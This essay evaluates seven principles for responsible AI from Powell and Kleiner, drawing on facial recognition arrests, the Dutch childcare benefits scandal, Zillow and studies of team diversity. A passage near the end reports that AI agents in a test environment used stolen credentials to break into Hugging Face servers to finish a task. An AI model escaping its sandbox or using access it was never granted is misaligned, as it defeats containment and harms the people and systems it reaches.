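Kleiner counts the company and its engineers as part of the box, so some of what is in it is easier to examine. Powell said that people often adjust the data or the model until they get the results they want, and that much of this goes unrecorded, although software for documenting such changes already exists. A company could start keeping these records right away. It would also need someone to answer customers' complaints. The CXOTalk host asked how far companies had got with this, but Powell talked about where they were investing in AI, which left the question unanswered.

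### Reclaim data rights for people

Kleiner likes to say that "we are our data," an idea he credits to Powell. He means that people and companies often first know us through the record of what we have said and done and what others have said about us. Someone who controls that record has some control over how the world treats us. Powell had campaigned on this since We the Data, her project with Intel.

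Kleiner asks his New York University students to imagine that a passing car photographs them leaving the wrong place with the wrong person. Software recognises the face, a relative's account posts the picture automatically, and a good marriage ends. When he first asked whether this would be a better world, nearly everyone said yes, because there would be no more secrets. By about 2014, when much of the technology existed, his students thought it would be much worse. This is only a classroom anecdote, but it suggests that people who give permission once and for all may be agreeing to something whose effects they cannot yet picture.

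Sheena Iyengar, a management professor at Columbia who studies choice, told Powell and Kleiner in an interview, "If it's easy, it's probably not real control." Clicking "OK" on a cookie notice is easy, but the person who clicks has little idea what happens next. Powell makes the same point about Amazon's buy button. In her view, real control requires weighing costs and benefits, and nobody has time to do that for every small decision, so people hand control over to their systems.

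Kleiner's solution is software, probably using AI, that would make it easy to open some of our data to others and restrict the rest. This is in tension with Iyengar's warning, though the two are compatible if a person thinks hard about the rules once and the software then applies them, much as an investor might instruct a broker. The result then depends on whose interests the software serves, and Kleiner himself says it would work "if it were trustworthy".

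He also suggests that a drug company that values his data should pay him "a few cents every time they use it". At three cents a use and ten uses a day, a person would earn about $110 a year. Meta took in about $164 billion in 2024 from some 3.3 billion daily users, or roughly $50 each. Even its entire revenue would not cover payments at this rate, and it probably uses most people's data far more than ten times a day. A drug company could easily pay the $3,000 it would owe for using the records of 100,000 patients once, but each patient would receive only three cents, which is less than an ordinary card payment costs to process. Kleiner concedes that such a system may not be worth building for one or two transactions. At scale, someone would also have to decide what counts as a use when a company trains a model once on a person's writing and then sells its answers for years.

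A more serious objection is that data about one person is often data about others. If a woman sells her DNA record, the buyer also learns something about her brother, who was not asked or paid. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models the effect on prices. Once other people have sold data that reveals a lot about you, you have less privacy left to protect, so you will accept less for your own data. Prices fall, and people share more than is good for them as a group, even though each agreed to sell. The economist Maximilian Kasy similarly counts individual privacy rights and market mechanisms among the approaches to AI governance that fail. Kleiner's software would not help the brother, because his sister's settings would control the sale. Rules that limit what buyers may do with the data would protect both of them.

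Powell's own advice to companies is hard to describe as reclaiming data rights. She told CXOTalk that they should involve the communities they serve in product development, because this makes people "want to give you that data". The company can then reuse what it learns and protect it as intellectual property. The people involved may well get a better product, but the company ends up owning more of what they know.

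### Confront and question bias

On his website, Art Kleiner describes AI as "a mirror to humanity". He told TechTarget that when people's assumptions about one another are "frozen into an AI system", they have dramatic effects, especially on vulnerable people. But he also thinks automation makes prejudice easier to notice. If a hundred managers each turn down a few women, they leave little evidence of bias, but an auditor can run hiring software on thousands of applications and count how many women it rejects.

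The mirror is a good image for software that learns from biased decisions. It fits less well with the problem Powell raised on CXOTalk, that even clean data from a known source often "does not actually represent the population of interest". A system can fail a group of people because its makers had too few examples of them. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 facial recognition algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training data matters a great deal. More varied photographs can reduce such errors, but adding more of the same records will not fix a hiring tool that has learned from years of prejudiced hiring, because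 those records contain the same prejudice.

Powell's facial recognition example is hypothetical, but police have arrested real people after false matches. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a robbery he had not committed. Officers handcuffed him in front of his wife and daughters and held him overnight in a crowded jail (Walker, 2024). The next day, detectives showed him photographs of the suspect. Williams held one next to his face, and it was plainly a different man. Detroit police later arrested Porcha Woodruff after another false match, when she was eight months pregnant. She had contractions in her cell, according to The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023). Cases were still coming to light in 2026, including that of a Tennessee woman who had spent about five months in jail over crimes in a state she said she had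 never visited.

Better training data would have made Williams's arrest less likely, but the police also misused the result. After the software picked out his old driving licence photograph, they put it in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had only watched the shop's video. Because the software looks for faces that resemble the suspect's, a witness may well choose the same innocent person, so the second identification adds very little evidence. Even a system that made equally few mistakes about everyone would sometimes pick out an innocent person who resembles the suspect. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it agreed to stop arresting people based only on a facial recognition match or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

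Looking for bias can also conflict with the third principle. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a company usually has to know which group people belong to, and data protection law restricts the use of this kind of information most tightly. The original AI Act let the makers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The 2026 amendment extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI, again only where strictly necessary. A person who wants proof that a lender's software is fair may have to give up some privacy about their ethnicity to get it.

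## What do the three principles about organisations require?

The last three principles are about the companies and governments that build and use AI. For accountability and loose coupling, Powell and Kleiner rely mainly on stories of organisations whose failures were at most partly due to software. For creative friction, Powell relies on a general argument about diverse decision makers and on academic research.

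### Hold stakeholders accountable

Kleiner's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which he and Powell heard about from a consultant and academic who had been caught up in it. He told Imaginize World that an AI program had predicted who was likely to commit benefit fraud and had picked out single parents, people with more than one job, and immigrants from Morocco and Turkey. By his account, the government forced 26,000 people to return benefits, many of them lost their houses, and 1,500 children were separated from their parents.

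Dutch parents pay for childcare and get part of the cost back from the tax authority. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. It was trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Officials manually checked the highest-scoring applications but could not see why the scores were high. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A low income also raised the score.

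The authority then ruined families by taking back the whole benefit if parents could not prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare bill in full. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for a few hundred could owe all €10,000. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which shut them out of affordable repayment plans. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

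Kleiner's figure of 26,000 matches an early estimate that Amnesty also used, but it is now too low, since the government's compensation scheme has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. His figure of 1,500 children is within the range of official counts. Statistics Netherlands first counted 1,115 children from affected families placed in care, and later more than 2,000 as it identified more victims. These counts do not show that the scandal caused the placements. When the agency compared affected families with similar ones, it found no sign that the scandal had made placements more likely, though critics dispute its method.

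Kleiner wrongly blames the whole scandal on "an AI-based program". The wrongful demands began around 2005, eight years before the authority introduced the model. In the best-known case, investigators suspected a single childminding agency and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it. Software selected some of the victims, but legislators wrote the harsh rules, officials applied them and judges approved them. This matters for a principle about accountability because blaming an algorithm could help those people avoid responsibility.

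Few of them faced serious consequences. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry, but his party won the election two months later and he remained prime minister until 2024. Prosecutors decided not to charge the tax authority, partly because the Dutch state is immune from prosecution. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million and then €3.7 million, which moved public money from one part of the state to another. Victims can claim at least €30,000 each, though many waited years for a full settlement. Powell understates the lack of consequences when she says in her slides that the government "was not fully held accountable".

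Casey Cerretani, the engineer who explained the engineering logic to Powell and Kleiner, proposes identifying the firms that directly or indirectly help an evil such as human trafficking and making sure that "you could not sell software to them ever". Kleiner replied that Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, already does something like this "on paper". He believed its licence ruled out military uses and surveillance that targets ethnic groups. Powell told CXOTalk, from memory, that Salesforce had warned its clients in the summer of 2023 about illegal material such as sexual images of children. She was probably thinking of the AI policy that Salesforce published that August. Among other things, it bars customers from letting AI make decisions with legal effects unless a human has the final say. The Dutch tax authority could have met that condition, because an official checked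 every application that the model flagged.

Kleiner sees enforcement as the hard part. He asked whether Salesforce would really cut off a surveillance company, or give it three strikes first. A seller that enforces its rules loses a customer, who can often buy similar software from a competitor. In 2018, more than 650 Salesforce employees asked their chief executive to reconsider the company's work for US Customs and Border Protection, but he kept the contract. Kleiner thinks AI will make abuses harder to hide, though he added that he could be "very wrong about that". Even if he is right, a lifetime ban for "indirectly" abetting something would need a careful appeals process to avoid repeating the Dutch mistake of imposing a ruinous penalty on the basis of suspicion.

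### Favor loosely coupled systems

Powell and Kleiner take their sixth principle from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They describe the accident in Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA*, an excerpt from their book. Early on 28 March 1979, a cooling circuit failed and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve that should have closed stayed open, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators concluded that the valve had closed and that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted.

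Perrow explained such accidents with two properties. A system is complex if its parts interact in ways that its operators do not expect and cannot directly see. It is tightly coupled if one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little chance for anyone to step in. Powell and Kleiner describe complexity mainly as the number of components and interactions, but for Perrow, hidden interactions mattered more than size. A car assembly line has thousands of parts, but anyone can see where it has stopped. A row of dominoes, the excerpt's example of tight coupling, is not complex. A university is complex, because its departments affect one another in unexpected ways, but it is loosely coupled, because a failed course in one department rarely shuts down another. Perrow thought that systems with both properties would eventually have serious accidents however well people ran them, and he called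 these accidents "normal".

He did not discuss AI, but the software designer Alan Chan, whom Powell and Kleiner quote, argues that AI makes organisations both more complex and more tightly coupled. Designers may learn only after an accident that some feature of the world was relevant. Powell and Kleiner add the example of an AI system that allocates supplies to maximise output. It would eliminate reserve stocks as waste, leaving the factory without a buffer in a shortage. This is plausible, but managers had been cutting stocks for decades without AI, and those cuts contributed more to the pandemic shortages than algorithms did.

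### Zillow's losses

The excerpt's main AI case is Zillow, an American property website that began buying homes in 2018 to resell them, using machine learning to predict what they would be worth. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the home-buying business and dismiss a quarter of its staff, about 2,000 people.

Powell and Kleiner write that Zillow had sold "only 17,000 homes out of the 27,000 it had purchased". These numbers match Zillow's quarterly reports, which add up to about 26,700 purchases and 16,900 sales by the end of September 2021. But "only" is misleading, because Zillow had bought 9,680 of those homes in the previous three months and needed time to renovate and sell them. The $304 million loss reported in the excerpt is also correct, but it is a write-down from a single quarter, or about $31,000 for each of the 9,790 homes Zillow still owned. Over the whole of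 2021, the home-buying division lost about $881 million.

Looser coupling could have limited how much money depended on Zillow's forecasts, though it would not have improved them. For instance, Zillow could have capped its purchases until it had sold the previous batch. Instead it bought two and a half times as many homes in the third quarter as in the second. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had also raised offers above the model's suggested prices to catch up with a competitor, so a better model might not have prevented the losses.

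Powell and Kleiner suggest that separating the home-buying business from the website "may have saved the company or at least part of its reputation". But the company survived. It closed the division and kept the website running, which suggests the two were already fairly loosely coupled.

John Sviokla, who has a Harvard doctorate in management information systems, told Powell and Kleiner that a closed box is "de facto tightly coupled". If he cannot see how a system weighs factors, he can only accept or reject its output. But this describes an opaque system, and opacity belongs with what Perrow called complexity. A spam filter can be opaque yet loosely coupled, since its users can recover a lost message from the spam folder, while a row of dominoes is transparent and tightly coupled. The distinction matters because explanations help with an opaque system, whereas a tightly coupled one needs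 delays, spare capacity and a way to undo mistakes. Sviokla's option to reject the output provides some slack, if rejecting it is easy and somebody has time to do it.

### NASA, Pixar and aircraft carriers

Powell and Kleiner apply the principle to organisations as well as machines. Their cautionary example is NASA, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. NASA had been launching shuttles with damaged rubber seals since 1981 and had classed the damage as an "acceptable risk". Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to a warning sign when nothing bad follows. She found the same organisational causes behind the breakup of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Powell and Kleiner connect this with tight coupling, but the practice went on for five years before Challenger was lost, so NASA had plenty of time to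 step in.

Their good example is Pixar, the animation studio. When a film is in trouble, its director can call in a "brain trust" of colleagues for a frank critique. Co-founder Ed Catmull explained that the group has no authority, so its members can speak freely and the director can listen without having to obey. Similar sessions in Pixar's technical departments failed at first, and improved only when Catmull's team presented them as "purely peers giving feedback to each other".

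Leaving directors free to ignore advice works for Pixar's films, because a director who ignores good advice can usually fix the script later. It is a strange lesson to draw for NASA, where managers were also free to ignore advice. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended against launching in such cold weather, and their own managers overruled them. Those engineers needed the power to stop the launch. A company about to release a dangerous AI system is in a position more like NASA's than Pixar's.

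Other researchers reject Perrow's pessimism. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can halt flight operations. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes. Perrow had doubted that an organisation could be both centralised enough to react quickly and decentralised enough to handle surprises, but carriers seem to switch between the two as conditions change. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found enough near misses to side mostly with Perrow.

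The carriers' record is encouraging, but their crews have spent decades perfecting the same manoeuvres. An AI company may replace its model several times a year and has much less experience of how each one fails. It can still copy the carriers' rule that anyone can stop the work.

The question of coupling now arises with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared ways of organising teams of agents. When the agents worked independently and nobody checked their answers before combining them, errors grew to about 17 times the level of a single agent. With a coordinating agent, errors grew to about four times that level. Independence alone therefore does not protect against errors, and some central checking can help. This does not fit easily with the excerpt's advice to push decisions down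 to the lowest possible level.

A more alarming case came in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. A test environment is supposed to be loosely coupled to the rest of the world, but the agents found connections that its designers had not meant to leave open. A company therefore cannot judge how loosely coupled its system is from the design alone.

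### Embrace creative friction

During Powell's interview on CXOTalk, Kleiner asked from the audience how an organisation could credibly show that it was taking risk into account. Powell answered with the seventh principle. If the people who make decisions differ in race, sex, culture, education and the way their minds work, she said, somebody will always be asking, "Have you thought about this?" They take longer to decide, and the decision "tends to cover more people". She also wanted companies to ask the communities a product would affect what best and worst outcomes they could imagine. She admitted that this takes more time and energy, and often more money.

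In her slides, Powell credits "Dr. David Stark's Research, Columbia University" without naming a study, and follows it with "More Diverse Teams Deliver". She probably meant *Diversity and Performance*, an experiment that Stark, a sociologist, wrote up with several colleagues and features on his web page.

In that experiment, reported in *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (2014), Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues had 180 people trade stocks for real money in 30 markets of six traders each. They ran it in Southeast Asia and North America, partly to see whether the result held in different cultures. In 16 markets, all the traders came from the dominant local ethnic group, while the other 14 each included at least one member of a minority. Everyone received the information needed to work out what the stocks were worth. The traders saw one another in a waiting room, then went to separate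 cubicles and traded anonymously by computer for ten rounds.

Prices matched true values 58 percent better in the diverse markets. Traders in the homogeneous markets were more likely to accept inflated offers, and prices there crashed harder when bubbles burst. Levine and colleagues think people place too much confidence in the judgement of others from their own ethnic group, and that the mere presence of someone from a different group makes everybody more careful.

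This result isn't evidence for the process Powell described. The traders were competitors, not a team, and they could not talk while trading, so nobody could ask whether the others had thought of something. The economist Varma (2014), in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, pointed out another problem. Because only the diverse markets contained minority traders, the experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from the effect of those particular traders, who might have been unusually talented. The researchers had tested everyone's pricing skill beforehand and found no difference between the two kinds of market, which weakens his point about talent. But to separate the two effects, they would have needed some markets made up entirely of minority traders.

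A study of mock juries comes closer to Powell's claim. Sommers (2006) showed 29 six-person juries a video of a Black defendant's trial for sexual assault. Fourteen juries were all White, and 15 had four White and two Black members. The diverse juries deliberated for an average of 51 minutes and the all-White juries for 38, but the difference was statistically significant only after Sommers adjusted for how divided the jurors were at the start. The diverse juries also discussed more facts of the case (30.5 against 25.9) and made fewer factual errors (4.1 against 7.3). Much of the improvement came from White jurors, who raised more facts and made fewer mistakes when they sat with Black jurors.

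So diversity can produce longer and more careful deliberation, at least when the subject is related to race. It is unclear whether the decisions were better, because only one of the 29 juries convicted, which left too little variation to compare verdicts.

### Later evidence on diversity and conflict

Larger reviews have found much less benefit from diversity in teams at work. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. On average, diverse teams did slightly better, but the correlation was below 0.1, so diversity accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in performance. The link was more positive for complex or creative work, which would include designing an AI system.

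Traylor, Dinh and colleagues examined the mechanism itself in *It's about the process, not the product*, using data from 38,304 teams. They found no reliable link between demographic diversity and how thoroughly teams exchanged and worked through information. However, members of diverse teams were more inclined to divide into "us" and "them".

On average, teams with more friction have not performed better either. Researchers once hoped that disagreement about the task, rather than personal quarrels, would help teams. A 2003 review found that it was associated with worse performance, and a 2012 review found almost no relationship. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025) found a negative relationship between performance and every kind of conflict it examined. Its *Online Appendix* reports average correlations with performance of −0.09 for disagreements about the task,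 −0.28 for personal conflict and −0.38 for struggles over status. Poor performance may cause some of the conflict, since a failing team has more to argue about. The effect of task conflict also varied widely between settings.

Most of these studies measured what a team achieved for its own organisation, but Powell's claim is about people outside the team, who may be harmed by something nobody on it thought of. A colleague who holds up a release for a month could lower a product team's measured productivity, and the delay could still be worth it. Powell may be right about that, but the research on team performance gives her little support. It does suggest how teams should argue, since disputes over status were the most damaging, and Pixar's reviews began to work in its technical departments once everyone took part as a peer.

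### Protecting people who disagree

Diverse opinions are no use to a company if the people who hold them keep quiet. An employee who delays a product may prevent harm to thousands of strangers, but she risks her own job, and her colleagues will notice what happens to her. How a company treats dissenters is therefore a better test of the seventh principle than who is on its teams.

OpenAI faced this test in October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News. OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly identify the information involved.

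The three dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI possible to monitor, and in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, they also said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

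Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real danger, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more readily against people who annoy its managers. OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the punishment, so even a fair decision would be hard for its remaining staff to trust. An independent body that could see the evidence and hear an appeal would help both sides. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients.
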